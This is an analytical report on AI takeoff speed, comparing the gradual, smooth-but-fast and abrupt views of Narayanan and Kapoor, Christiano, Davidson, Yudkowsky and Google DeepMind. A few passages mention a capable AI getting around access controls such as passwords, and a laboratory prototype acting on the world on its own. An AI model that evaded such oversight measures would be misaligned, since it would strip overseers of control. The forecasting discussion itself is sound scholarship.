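# Whether the Step from Today's Commercial and Military AI to Superhuman Systems Is Gradual or Abrupt

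## What "gradual" and "abrupt" mean

Companies and armed forces receive artificial intelligence (AI) as a series of products, each somewhat better than the last. Some observers infer that systems more capable than any human expert will arrive the same way, with years of visible warning. Others expect such systems to emerge inside a few laboratories, well ahead of anything in ordinary use. The two groups often argue about different things, because a process can be gradual by one measure and abrupt by another.

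A law office that drafts contracts with an AI assistant, or a military headquarters that summarises intelligence reports with one, might get a new version every few months. Each version makes fewer mistakes, and the staff adjust within a week. After three years, a partner or a colonel might reasonably expect the fourth to bring more of the same, though they have seen only what suppliers chose to sell them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, recounts that four laboratories released major new models within 25 days in late 2025. An office that updates its software every quarter would have seen at most one of those steps, and none of the models that laboratories had trained but not released. Past updates are good evidence about future updates, but whether they are also evidence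 about the arrival of superhuman systems depends on how closely products and their effects follow what the best models can do.

### From a new method to ordinary use

*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, divides the development of a technology into stages. Invention means developing a new method, such as the large language model, that extends what AI can do. Application, which they call "innovation", means building a product on that method. Diffusion is the spread of the product through organisations. A review in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, gives a legal example: the next language model is an invention, a research tool for lawyers that runs on it is an application, and diffusion happens when law firms adopt the tool in large numbers.

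The adoption lag is the time between a capability existing in a frontier model (one of the most capable in existence, released or not) and its being in ordinary use. Estimates vary widely depending on what is counted. Sarma and colleagues compare American manufacturing, which showed sector-wide productivity gains two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity, with ChatGPT, which had 100 million users within two months of its launch. The comparison somewhat overstates the difference in speed, because opening an account comes at the start of diffusion and a gain in productivity comes near its end.

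In this report, a "superhuman" system is one that outperforms the best human experts at nearly all cognitive work. Some programs are already superhuman in a narrow sense. The best chess program had a rating of 3643 in 2024, against a human record of 2882. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) translates that gap into an expected win rate of 98.8% against the strongest human player of all time.

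Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI, and takeoff speed refers to how long that takes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if it took months or years, and fast if it took minutes to days, according to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to his book *Superintelligence*.

Karnofsky, in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), applied the term "transformative AI" to AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The Alignment Forum's *Transformative AI* points out that this definition refers to effects, while terms like "superintelligence" refer to abilities. So a superhuman system that sat unused in a laboratory would not be transformative, while AI well short of superhuman could be if enough of the economy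 ran on it.

### Capability, use and effect

This section distinguishes between AI's capability, use and effect. Capability is what the best existing model can do. Use is how much work people hand over to AI. Effect is the resulting change in output, employment or military power. Any of the three can rise steadily or show a discontinuity, a sudden jump equal to many years of progress on the earlier trend.

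Steady growth in capability can produce a sudden change in use, because usefulness often has a threshold. Suppose a clerical job has 100 steps and one error anywhere spoils the result. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes the job 37% of the time, and one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time completes it 90% of the time. Even if the model's developer saw the error rate shrink over several releases, the office would see the job go abruptly from not worth automating to automated.

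Conversely, an abrupt gain in capability can come into use gradually, over years, if procurement rules, security clearances or liability delay it. In a written debate on takeoff (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that scientists can already design a vaccine in a day and bureaucracy takes up the rest of the time, so a faster designer would change little.

The pace of use also doesn't determine the pace of its effects. An army might introduce a new planning tool unit by unit over ten years of peace, then see the effect in the first week of a war. A hundred million people can start using a product within weeks, while their employers take years to reorganise work around it. Because the pace can change between capability and use, and again between use and effect, all eight combinations of gradual and abrupt are possible across the three.

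If capability rises fast inside laboratories while diffusion stays slow, outsiders can observe little until a laboratory deploys its systems. Sarma and colleagues note that some people find this the most worrying case. Modest improvements can also transform the economy without a jump in the models' capability, if diffusion is quick.

A system could also affect the world without first entering ordinary use. Yudkowsky expects the decisive system to be a research prototype, far more advanced than anything on sale at the time, that acts on the world directly. In that case, the law office would still see steady updates, but they would stop mattering once the prototype acted.

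Sarma (2017) argues in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that takeoff speed refers to the rate at which the systems' intelligence changes, although many readers picture a fast takeoff as a fast upheaval. The paper also claims that a fast takeoff would disrupt society less than a slow one if designers had given the systems the right values, because more intelligent systems would act with more skill. This second claim depends heavily on that condition, which the definition does not require.

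### Smooth in inputs, smooth in time

Even capability alone can be gradual or abrupt depending on what it is measured against. Engineers usually plot it against inputs (computing power, research effort and data), while others plot it against time. If the inputs start to grow faster, capability can still rise smoothly relative to them while turning sharply upward over time.

Bostrom's formula, as *Superintelligence 6* gives it, makes the dependence plain:

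rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Suppose each step in capability requires 1,000 researcher-years, so a laboratory with 1,000 researchers takes one step a year. If AI systems then join the research and the effective workforce grows fivefold each year, the laboratory takes five steps the next year and 25 the year after. Each step still requires the same effort, and each model is one step better than its predecessor, but a customer who looks once a year sees an improvement of one step, then five, then 25.

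Growth of that order is in line with published scenarios. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) sketches a conservative scenario in which AI research effort grows fivefold a year for a decade after it matches the human effort, and an aggressive one in which it grows 25-fold. Nobody has measured either rate.

The assumption that every step takes the same amount of research is generous, though. If each step takes twice as much research as the one before, fivefold annual growth in effort produces a steady pace of about 2.3 steps a year, with no acceleration. Raising the growth to 25-fold only doubles that pace. Anyone who argues from accelerating inputs to accelerating capability therefore has to explain how quickly the problems get harder.

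*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a mathematical study of pacts to restrain AI development, contains a model with both ingredients:

dF/dt = φ(F) · (xK)^ε

Here F is frontier capability, which runs from 0, where AI automates the engineering of machine learning, to 1, where AI surpasses human scientists in every domain. K is the total stock of computing power, x is the share of it that goes to capability research, and φ is the productivity of that research. The exponent ε is set at one half, so quadrupling computing power only doubles the pace. In the model, computing power doubles every six months, so the pace doubles every year if x stays constant. φ also rises tenfold between F = 0 and F = 1.

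If the passage from 0 to 1 took two years, the final pace would be 40 times the initial pace (a factor of four from computing power and ten from productivity). These numbers are assumptions chosen to calibrate the model. Every quantity in the equation changes continuously, yet three months at the final pace would deliver as much as ten years at the initial pace. The engineer who denied that there had been a jump and the law office that insisted on one would therefore both be right. Shah and colleagues, for instance, plan on continuity with respect to inputs but explicitly do not assume it with respect to time.

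### Christiano's doubling test

Intelligence is hard to measure, so in 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed looking at the economy instead. He calls a takeoff "slow", meaning gradual, if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) quotes his test in full.

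The annual growth rate that doubles output in T years is 2^(1/T) − 1, which is about 19% for four years and 100% for one year. At 3% a year, roughly the familiar rate, doubling takes more than 23 years. An economy that starts at 100 and meets the gradual condition evenly grows to 119, 141, 168 and 200 over four years, and might then reach 400 a year later. Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* uses "explosive" only for growth above 30% a year. Growth in Christiano's slow case stays below that rate for four years, at about six times the familiar rate, and then may go far above it.

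Growth during the four-year doubling also doesn't have to be even. The essay *A slow takeoff might still look fast* describes an economy in which AI can replace human workers perfectly and AI output triples every year. Total output first doubles within a single year when AI goes from matching human output to producing three times as much. If human output is constant, total output grows by about 2%, 7%, 20% and 50% in the four years before that. This amounts to 98% growth over the four years, and a little ordinary growth in human output would bring the total past a doubling. This takeoff therefore counts as slow, even though growth would have looked ordinary for the first year or two.

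Readers take the label "slow" to mean that powerful AI is far off, which the test does not imply. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues for the terms "smooth" and "sharp" instead.

Economic history offers some support for expecting the gradual pattern. AI Impacts searched estimates of world output for cases in which output doubled over some period without first having doubled over a period four times as long. It found only two, both before 3000 BC, and the records for the earlier one are sparse. The industrial revolution was not one of them. But the earlier case appears to coincide with the beginning of agriculture, one of the two transitions Karnofsky uses as benchmarks in defining transformative AI. Two ancient and poorly documented cases are weak evidence either way.

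A more serious limitation is that the test measures AI's effect on the economy and not its capability. Yudkowsky expects world output to stay on trend until a superhuman system ends the world as we know it. His scenario would fail the test even if capability had grown smoothly in the laboratory. A sudden leap in capability could pass if its products reached the market slowly enough. According to *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson elsewhere uses a measure closer to capability, which is the time from AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them.

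The main positions in the debate differ on capability, use and effect as follows.

| Position | Proponent | Capability of the best model | Use | Effect on the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small steps in use | Narayanan and Kapoor | Keeps improving, without a fast takeoff | Spreads slowly, at the pace of organisations | Large in the end, over decades |
| Smooth but very fast | Christiano | Climbs without a large jump, possibly very steeply by the calendar | Weaker systems enter wide use before much stronger ones exist | Output doubles in four years before it first doubles in one |
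| Abrupt jump | Yudkowsky | A prototype leaps far ahead of commercial products | Regulation and reluctance hold back earlier AI | Output stays near its trend until a sudden break |

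## The case that AI advances through small steps in use

The view that AI will keep arriving in small steps is compatible with rapid improvement in models. In "AI as Normal Technology", their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor think capabilities will likely keep increasing indefinitely, and they believe their argument would hold even if researchers could speed up progress in AI methods at will. They doubt that a better model changes much by itself. The technologies they call "normal" include electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform whole economies.

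Narayanan and Kapoor restated the thesis in September 2025 in a guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They argued that a long chain of causes lies between a gain in capability and its effect on society, and that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, so firms, regulators and users have many chances to shape the outcome. Interest in their essay had risen after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users that summer. They found this strange, since they had never predicted that capabilities would hit a wall, and a breakthrough the next day wouldn't have counted against their thesis either. The position is consistent, but nobody can test it against news from the laboratories. The evidence has to come from AI's use and effects, which by their own account arrive late.

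### Between a better model and a useful one

Narayanan and Kapoor think that test scores, which people usually take as a sign that a model is ready for work, are poor predictors of its usefulness. GPT-4, from 2023, reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam. But the exam mostly tests knowledge of the subject, which language models retrieve well, and few of the other skills that a practising lawyer needs. Sorting legal requests by area of law is easy to score because it has right answers. Preparing a court filing is harder to score because it takes judgement about strategy, on which good lawyers differ, but automating it would change the profession far more. Narayanan and Kapoor think that in other fields too, the easier a task is to measure, the less it tends to resemble professional work. They would rather give professionals a finished product and observe the results. When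 they wrote, such studies had mostly found modest gains.

Their examples come from models that are now old. The philosopher Dan Williams recounts in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026) that in 2026 AI systems found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software, and a mathematician working with Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Both results came from outside exams, but in both kinds of work a reviewer can check an answer quickly, by running the program or feeding the proof to a checker, so a benchmark can come close to the job itself. The complaint about benchmarks applies more strongly to court filings.

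A model can be capable of a task but not reliable enough to do it unsupervised. Narayanan and Kapoor call this the capability–reliability gap and give the example of a food delivery app that works 80% of the time. A household that ordered once a week would miss about ten dinners a year. The methods that make a product more reliable are often specific to that product, so the next model doesn't automatically close the gap. In February 2026 the two published a paper with others that proposed measuring reliability separately from accuracy, because reliability lags, according to a notice from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2026). Poor reliability slows adoption, but this obstacle can disappear suddenly, as in the example of the 100-step clerical job.

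Some of the gap has already closed. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of AI agents, models that carry out long series of actions by themselves, had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Narayanan, Kapoor and colleagues pointed out that the "single prompt" was thousands of lines long and that Google had released neither the prompt nor the code. They still counted the experiment as part of the growing evidence that agents can work for very long periods with little or no human help.

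Adoption is even slower where mistakes can ruin lives. Narayanan and Kapoor earlier listed about 50 applications that predict what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, and found that most used decades-old statistical methods. They say safety is a major reason, because testers can't easily foresee how a complicated model will fail. A sepsis prediction tool from Epic, a hospital software company, looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis, so the test data partly contained the answer.

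American rules on medical devices and the European Union's AI Act legally require this caution, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow adoption to remain normal for high-stakes tasks. Their expectation is more plausible for hospitals and courts than for a company that writes software for its own use, because regulators seldom review such software in advance.

### How factories took up electricity

Even a reliable and legal tool can bring little benefit if the organisation using it does not change. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with the electrification of factories, drawing on the economic historian Paul David.

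A steam-powered factory typically had one large engine, which turned a long shaft under the ceiling. Belts carried the motion from the shaft to the machines. Every machine had to stand within reach of the shaft, even when the work called for a different order. When owners first bought electric motors, many put a big one where the steam engine had stood and kept the shafts and belts, so their factories made goods in much the same way as before.

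Larger gains came after owners gave each machine its own motor. Machines no longer had to line up under a shaft, so owners could place them in the order a product passed through them, and they redesigned whole factories around the production line. Narayanan and Kapoor add that workers got more autonomy, which required new ways of hiring and training. Firms learned all this by experiment, in one industry after another. Electricity made little difference to the productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station in 1882.

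A law office that adds an AI assistant but still sends every draft through the same chain of reviewers has arguably adopted a new tool without reorganizing its work around it.

The comparison with electric motors is good evidence that a technology's effects arrive slowly, but weaker evidence that invention is slow. Motors worked long before factories made good use of them, and engineers kept improving them in the meantime. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore need a further argument to show that slow adoption holds back the technology itself.

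### What developers can learn only from use

The case for gradual progress rests on a feedback loop. Developers release a product, people use it, and the developers learn from its failures what to fix. The improved version can take on harder work, which produces new failures. If each round takes a long time, invention is slow, however clever the developers are.

Some feedback loops run very fast. AlphaZero learned within hours to play chess better than any human by playing against itself. It could learn this quickly because a computer can simulate chess exactly and losing a game does no harm. Self-driving cars improve through the same kind of loop, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, but they needed more than two decades because safety limited how much larger each round could be than the last.

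In 2004 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a race for driverless vehicles over roughly 150 miles of the Mojave desert, and the best entrant covered less than eight. The following year, five vehicles finished a course of similar length. Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project, opened a driverless taxi service to the general public only in 2020, in Phoenix, a decade after someone who read about the 2005 race might reasonably have expected to own such a car. By 2026 passengers could hail driverless cars in several American cities, but most people still drove themselves.

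Unlike the desert, public roads have cyclists and roadworks, and they produce so many unusual situations that developing self-driving cars took far longer than expected, as Prospect relates in an article on the thesis. Engineers can't list these situations in advance, and field trials supply the data for training the next generation of software, according to Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*. If a dangerous situation occurs once in ten million miles and engineers need 100 examples of it, 100 test cars each driving 50,000 miles a year would take 200 years to collect them. A fleet of 10,000 cars would take two years. But no city would welcome 10,000 cars whose makers hadn't dealt with the danger, so the fleet has to grow in stages. Air travel also became safer partly through the lessons American investigators drew from each crash, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *We Need New Rules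 for Self-Driving Cars*.

Office staff know things that nobody has written down, such as which client expects a phone call before the contract arrives, and a model can't learn them from text. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the loop to run separately in each sector, and for complex tasks perhaps in each organisation. Privacy rules and commercial secrecy limit how much a developer can learn from one firm and use for another. New scientific and social knowledge often requires experiments on people, such as drug trials and tests of economic policies, and societies won't let AI developers run as many of these as they like.

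How much this slows AI depends on how much valuable work resembles driving rather than chess. Programming and mathematics have proved closer to chess than many people expected, because computers can check so many of the results. Even in driving, lessons spread more easily than through human apprenticeship, because once engineers have learned one, a software update gives it to every car in the fleet. When a driverless service reaches a new city, residents may see the cars go from absent to common within a few years, after two decades of steps that mostly engineers noticed.

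### Why Narayanan and Kapoor put the limits outside the model

Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the idea that AI is climbing a single scale of intelligence, past animals and then people. They think intelligence is neither well defined nor measurable on one scale, especially across species. They focus instead on power, the ability to change one's environment. People today have nearly the same biology as their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate because they have accumulated knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor consider AI another such tool, and they see no useful sense in which it is more intelligent than people who use it.

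Chess is an exception because speed matters so much that a human working with a chess program can hardly do better than follow its moves. "AI as Normal Technology" argues that few real tasks are like this, and that in many others chance limits performance to a level skilled people already nearly reach. It therefore predicts that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, particularly teams using simple software, at forecasting political events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interest. A large and lasting lead for machines over the best human teams would refute the forecasting prediction, while a tie would be consistent with it.

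Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years, objected that evolution never selected people for accurate forecasts, so there is no reason to think they forecast as well as possible. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor replied that human ability has never depended on biology alone. Better polls and training improve human forecasters, and research with AI may improve the training. The claim that people can keep level with AI at forecasting is bold, and anyone can test it, if simple tools are enough. It still holds if people keep up only by handing more and more of the forecasting to AI, but it is then much less interesting.

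What an AI system can do also depends on the access people give it. Those who fear superintelligence mostly assume that very capable systems will become powerful, and try to give them good values. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead keep capable systems from gaining dangerous power, using methods that engineers already apply to other software: access only to what a task requires, automatic shut-offs, audits and monitoring. In their view, a system can't remove these limits by improving its own design, because the limits lie outside it. This is convincing for limits such as laws and budgets, but less so for passwords, which a more capable system may be better at getting around.

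### Whether AI escapes the usual delays

*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) attributes the essay's popularity mainly to readers' wish that it were true. That may be so, but it isn't evidence against the essay's argument. Better objections concern the delays.

AI might help to install itself, whereas electric motors couldn't redesign a factory. An agent could write the code that links a new tool to a firm's old database, interview staff about their unwritten rules and draft the new procedures. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the hardest obstacles aren't technical. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks, because modernising it means reforming slow institutions. Earlier software has also taken over much of the work that was easy to speed up, so AI often helps with a step that wasn't causing delays. Narayanan and Kapoor mention in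 AI as Normal Technology that OpenAI sends engineers to customers such as the farm machinery maker John Deere, which suggests that in 2025 the models couldn't yet manage their own installation.

The reply is strong for air traffic control but weaker for any market that newcomers can enter, because a new firm has no old way of working to change. If a dozen people with AI can found a law office that charges half the usual fee, clients can move to it without any established office reorganising.

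Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish deployment, which makes a model available, from diffusion, which happens as people use it. Software can reach users faster than machinery, and a laboratory can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight. But they report that almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users were using them on any given day. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, Lee Vinsel (2026) similarly told an audience of historians that people's adoption of generative AI is normal to the point of boredom.

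The two authors have, however, partly changed their view on this point. They first attributed the feeling of an unprecedented rush to a cognitive bias, but in the guide on AI as Normal Technology they wrote that they had been wrong. People once had years to get used to the internet while they waited for computers to become affordable, and instant release has removed that buffer. The two authors still think instant release has made diffusion only slightly faster.

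Narayanan and Kapoor make a larger exception for deliberate harm. In a May 2026 answer to the journalist Derek Thompson, they noted that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt the technology. A hospital may therefore take ten years to benefit from a capability that criminals can use against it in the first month. Against attackers, they rely on stronger defences throughout society.

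The incremental view is hardest to defend for a laboratory that develops AI only for its own use. Thompson calls the essay one of the best pieces of writing on AI, then asks what would follow if it were wrong and discusses recursive self-improvement, a cycle in which AI builds better AI. A laboratory that uses its own models doesn't need a hospital's approval and has no clients to retrain. Its staff know the models well, much of its work is software, and a failed experiment usually wastes computing time rather than killing anyone. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the company's progress from people writing all the code, to chatbots supplying snippets, to agents that can write entire files.

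Narayanan and Kapoor's answer to this objection has shifted. The technology publisher Tim O'Reilly recounts an earlier conversation in which Narayanan expected recursive self-improvement to follow the usual patterns. The two defended this view in the guide on AI as Normal Technology, arguing that a better technical design can't overcome bottlenecks outside the system, but they conceded in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves self-improvement. By July 2026, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) was defending the framework "unless and until" a discontinuity such as self-improvement arrives. He still maintained that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

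The following month, Narayanan and Kapoor used two case studies to argue that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research, according to *At a glance*, an index of their essays. In October, Narayanan argued in *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), an episode of The Ezra Klein Show, that AI is similar enough to past revolutionary technologies for their history to serve as a guide.

Narayanan may well be right about jobs, which could change gradually even after a breakthrough, for the same reasons that delayed the factories. But slow adoption on roads, in hospitals and in law offices can't slow a laboratory that doesn't depend on it. The laboratory could build a superhuman system while its customers were still learning to use a model from two years before. The incremental view therefore gives good reason to expect gradual change in most workplaces, but much less reason to expect years of warning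 about what the best models can do.

### Doubting the speed but not the direction

Williams shares much of the caution but concedes more to the other side. Williams breaks the opposing view into three predictions: AI will soon automate most of the work of building AI, the resulting loop will quickly produce systems far beyond the most capable people, and those systems will transform the world very shortly afterwards. Each prediction includes a direction, a speed and a scale. Williams calls it responsible scepticism to accept that AI is improving rapidly and that machines could in principle reproduce human abilities, while doubting the predicted speed and scale. One general reason for doubt is that changes so large and fast rarely happen, so anyone who predicts one needs unusually good evidence.

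Williams counts Narayanan among the responsible sceptics, but disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that superintelligence, as people usually conceive of it, is an incoherent idea. Williams thinks the best sceptical arguments do not change the direction in which AI is heading, but are reasons to think that self-improvement may be slower than its proponents expect, superhuman systems more uneven and less powerful, and the transformation more gradual. Williams finds none of these arguments decisive, and the bolder forecasters seem to have the better record on capabilities. In a 2022 tournament, proven forecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI achieved one in July 2025. Williams also cites an assessment by the research organisation METR that Anthropic's models have improved at nearly twice their earlier rate since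 October 2025, with AI itself probably responsible for most of the current acceleration. The argument that such changes are rare becomes somewhat weaker each time one of the intermediate steps happens.

The two camps can be close in practice. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) brought together Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a sceptic about speed whose median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50%, and Erdil put it at around 20%. At Erdil's odds, a plan that allowed only for small steps would fail about one time in five.

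## The case for smooth progress that is still very fast

The middle position is that AI will improve in small steps but still go from roughly human-level to superhuman in only a few years. *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* (2019) gives a small example. In 2014 generative adversarial networks, an early type of image-making program, produced poor black-and-white pictures of human faces. By late 2018 programs of the same type produced nearly photorealistic ones. Each paper in between improved slightly on the last and used more computing power.

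Gradual progress can also leave competitors far apart. The same essay points out that rifles improved only a little each decade, yet countries rich enough to make them had a large advantage over countries that weren't. A company or state could likewise build a commanding lead in AI without a sudden leap.

### Why a worse version should come first

Paul Christiano, who proposed the doubling test, made the main argument for this position in his essay "Takeoff speeds". His summary, *Arguments about fast takeoff* (2018), reduces it to two premises. The first is that a worse version of a machine is easier to build than a good one, so somebody will probably build it earlier. The second is that a slightly worse version of a superhuman system would affect the world almost as much. If both premises hold, AI that is merely very powerful will have transformed the world before anyone builds superhuman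 AI.

Christiano also puts the argument in terms of money, in a passage Yudkowsky quotes in their debate. If a company can raise $100 billion to train a system capable of taking over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worthwhile for someone to raise $50 billion for a system that would only transform the world, and to collect six months of enormous profits. Similarly, a rival could have spent less money earlier on a system that gave it a large military advantage, and used that advantage to seize the first company's assets.

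The argument depends on there being many well-funded competitors. Christiano told Yudkowsky that something is easier to improve when people have spent little on it. Before DeepMind took up the board game Go, the competition was closer to a lone programmer than to a large team, so a well-funded newcomer could advance the field a long way at once. He expected that by the time anyone could build a superhuman system, the industry would have spent trillions of dollars on research and the cheap improvements would be gone.

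His first premise is hard to dispute. The second is weaker, because a slightly worse system can be useless, as with the clerical job that one error in 100 steps would ruin. Christiano answers that developers want their systems to be useful, and will accept a slower or more expensive system to get an important ability early. The first model that could do the clerical job might therefore take all night and cost more than the clerk. It would improve from there, so the office would have warning before it was worth using in the clerk's place.

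Programming has so far gone roughly as Christiano expected. In 2021 he predicted poor coding assistants, then slightly less poor ones, which would speed up programming a great deal before any superhuman system existed. Anthropic reports that AI in its own offices went from writing snippets of code to writing entire files, which fits that prediction. But programmers can adopt a new tool without asking anyone's permission, so programming is a favourable example for his view. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

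### How people fill the gaps

A second reason to expect smooth progress is that people do whatever AI can't. Imagine a project of 100 tasks that must be done in sequence, each of which takes a person one day. At first AI does five of them and people do the other 95. Later AI does 15, then 60. The project speeds up each time, and there is no single day when AI takes over from the staff.

How smoothly this ends depends on how fast the AI works. The table compares the speed of the whole project with that of people working without AI, for an AI that does a task ten times as fast as a person and for one that does it 1,000 times as fast.

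| Tasks done by AI | Speed of project if AI is 10 times as fast | Speed of project if AI is 1,000 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 15 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 60 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 99 | 9.2 | 91 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 |

Handing over the last task makes the project only 9% faster with the slower AI, but 11 times as fast with the faster one. In the faster case, the staff had been waiting a full day for one person while everything else took a couple of hours.

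Christiano expects people to stop being this kind of bottleneck before AI replaces them. He thinks AI will by then be able to do the last task left to a person tolerably well, and the person will remain only because they do it a bit better. A manager would drop the person as soon as the delay outweighed the improvement in quality, which might happen well before AI matched them. This seems right where AI improves gradually at the last task, but it fails where a law requires a human signature, because the manager then can't trade quality for speed.

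AI research is a project of this kind. Christiano expects that at some point AI will make the whole field advance twice as fast, after allowing for every bottleneck. He suggested that the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. If each doubling kept taking half as long as the one before, the infinite series would take a year in total. Something would stop it first, such as a shortage of chips, but a process without any jump could still take very little time.

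### Davidson's model of the passage

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) estimates how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive work, measured by economic value, to being able to do all of it. Tom Davidson wrote it for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy before most people had used an AI agent, and it is now best read as the founding model of the middle position.

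The model ranks every AI system by the "effective compute" that went into its training:

effective compute = computing power × quality of the algorithms

Developers can raise effective compute by spending more on training, buying better chips or finding better algorithms. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson guesses that AI able to do all tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them. He expects effective compute to grow more than fivefold a year, and thinks it could grow 100-fold. The 10,000-fold gap would take almost six years to close at fivefold annual growth, three years at about 22-fold and two years at 100-fold.

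Growth that fast comes from a feedback loop. Better AI can do more work, which attracts investment, and it speeds up research on chips and algorithms. Davidson guessed that AI able to do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks would already have automated between 20% and 40% of the tasks in AI research, making that research 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast. The effect gets stronger as AI takes on more of the tasks. In his simulations, the passage would have taken about two and a half times as long without automation.

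Davidson's median estimate for the transition was three years, with a 25% chance that it would take less than one year and a 20% chance of more than ten. *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, a set of slides on the model, includes an aggressive case of about half a year and a conservative case of about 16 years.

He expected clearly superhuman AI within another year, because training a model takes far more computing power than running it. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* reproduces his sample calculation. If 20,000 researchers double the quality of AI software every two years, each doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. Suppose the problems are 100 times harder by the time AI matches people, so the next doubling takes four million researcher-years. A laboratory that had just trained such a system could run 100 million copies on a tenth of the same chips, and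 they would finish that doubling in about a month, even allowing for some waste.

The model includes a penalty for researchers who get in one another's way and another for tasks that AI can't do. The reviewer in *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* tried different settings and found it hard to remove the acceleration without making one of these penalties larger than economists usually observe. But the model's own "conservative" settings also removed it. And 100 million researchers appearing at once might get in one another's way more than any human workforce has.

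The 10,000-fold gap is the least certain of the main inputs. Davidson points out that people may have automated more than 80% of the cognitive tasks done in 1700, when most people farmed, without getting any closer to automating everything. AI might likewise reach 20% by automating tasks that suit it, such as those with plenty of training data and easily checked answers, and then take much longer to automate the rest.

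Davidson also expected investors to start spending heavily on AI in about 2034, which already looked far too late when *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* appeared in mid-2023. Early investment brings capable AI sooner, but it may lengthen the transition from capable to superhuman AI. Part of the speed in Davidson's fastest cases comes from developers suddenly using a much larger share of the world's chips, and they can't repeat that jump during the transition if they have already made it.

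Davidson and Houlden (2025) later looked more closely at the last part of the passage in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They start from AI that can replace each researcher at a laboratory with 30 equally able copies, all thinking 30 times as fast. They assume that the laboratory gets no more chips and that nobody pauses to check the results. They estimate about a 60% chance that better software alone would then deliver more than three years of progress in under a year, and about a 20% chance that it would deliver more than ten. For comparison, GPT-2, which could barely keep to a subject, came out three years before the first version of ChatGPT.

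They think a year in which AI progress ran more than 30 times faster than usual would require a fundamentally new approach. They place themselves between people who doubt that any such acceleration will occur and people who expect it to be extreme. They call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

Both models assume that capability rises smoothly with effective compute, so they provide no evidence that progress will be smooth. They are good evidence that smooth progress can be very fast.

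### Google DeepMind's bet on continuity

Google DeepMind's safety plan of April 2025 gives reasons to expect smooth progress. Shah and colleagues assume "approximate continuity", meaning that AI's general capabilities rise fairly smoothly and predictably, without large jumps, as developers add computing power, research effort and data. Their plan can tolerate some surprises, as long as these are rare, confined to narrow skills and too small to take a model from hopeless to reliable in one step.

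One reason to expect smooth progress is that when thousands of researchers work on a technology, they divide it into many smaller problems. If progress requires solving all of them, a breakthrough on one leaves the others as bottlenecks. If the problems are alternative routes to the same end, progress is the sum of many contributions, and one team's breakthrough barely changes the total. Shah and colleagues add that heavily researched technologies have rarely made large jumps.

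They also draw on tests of existing models. One research team predicted a model's average error across 17 tasks to within a percentage point, using a twentieth of the computing power that went into the model. Predictions of broad benchmark scores were less accurate and could be off by up to 20 points after a tenfold increase in computing power. Scores on single tasks sometimes rose sharply without warning. But Shah and colleagues found only a few cases in which a model went from guessing to more than 90% correct, and in both of their examples developers had used roughly ten times as much computing power as for the previous model.

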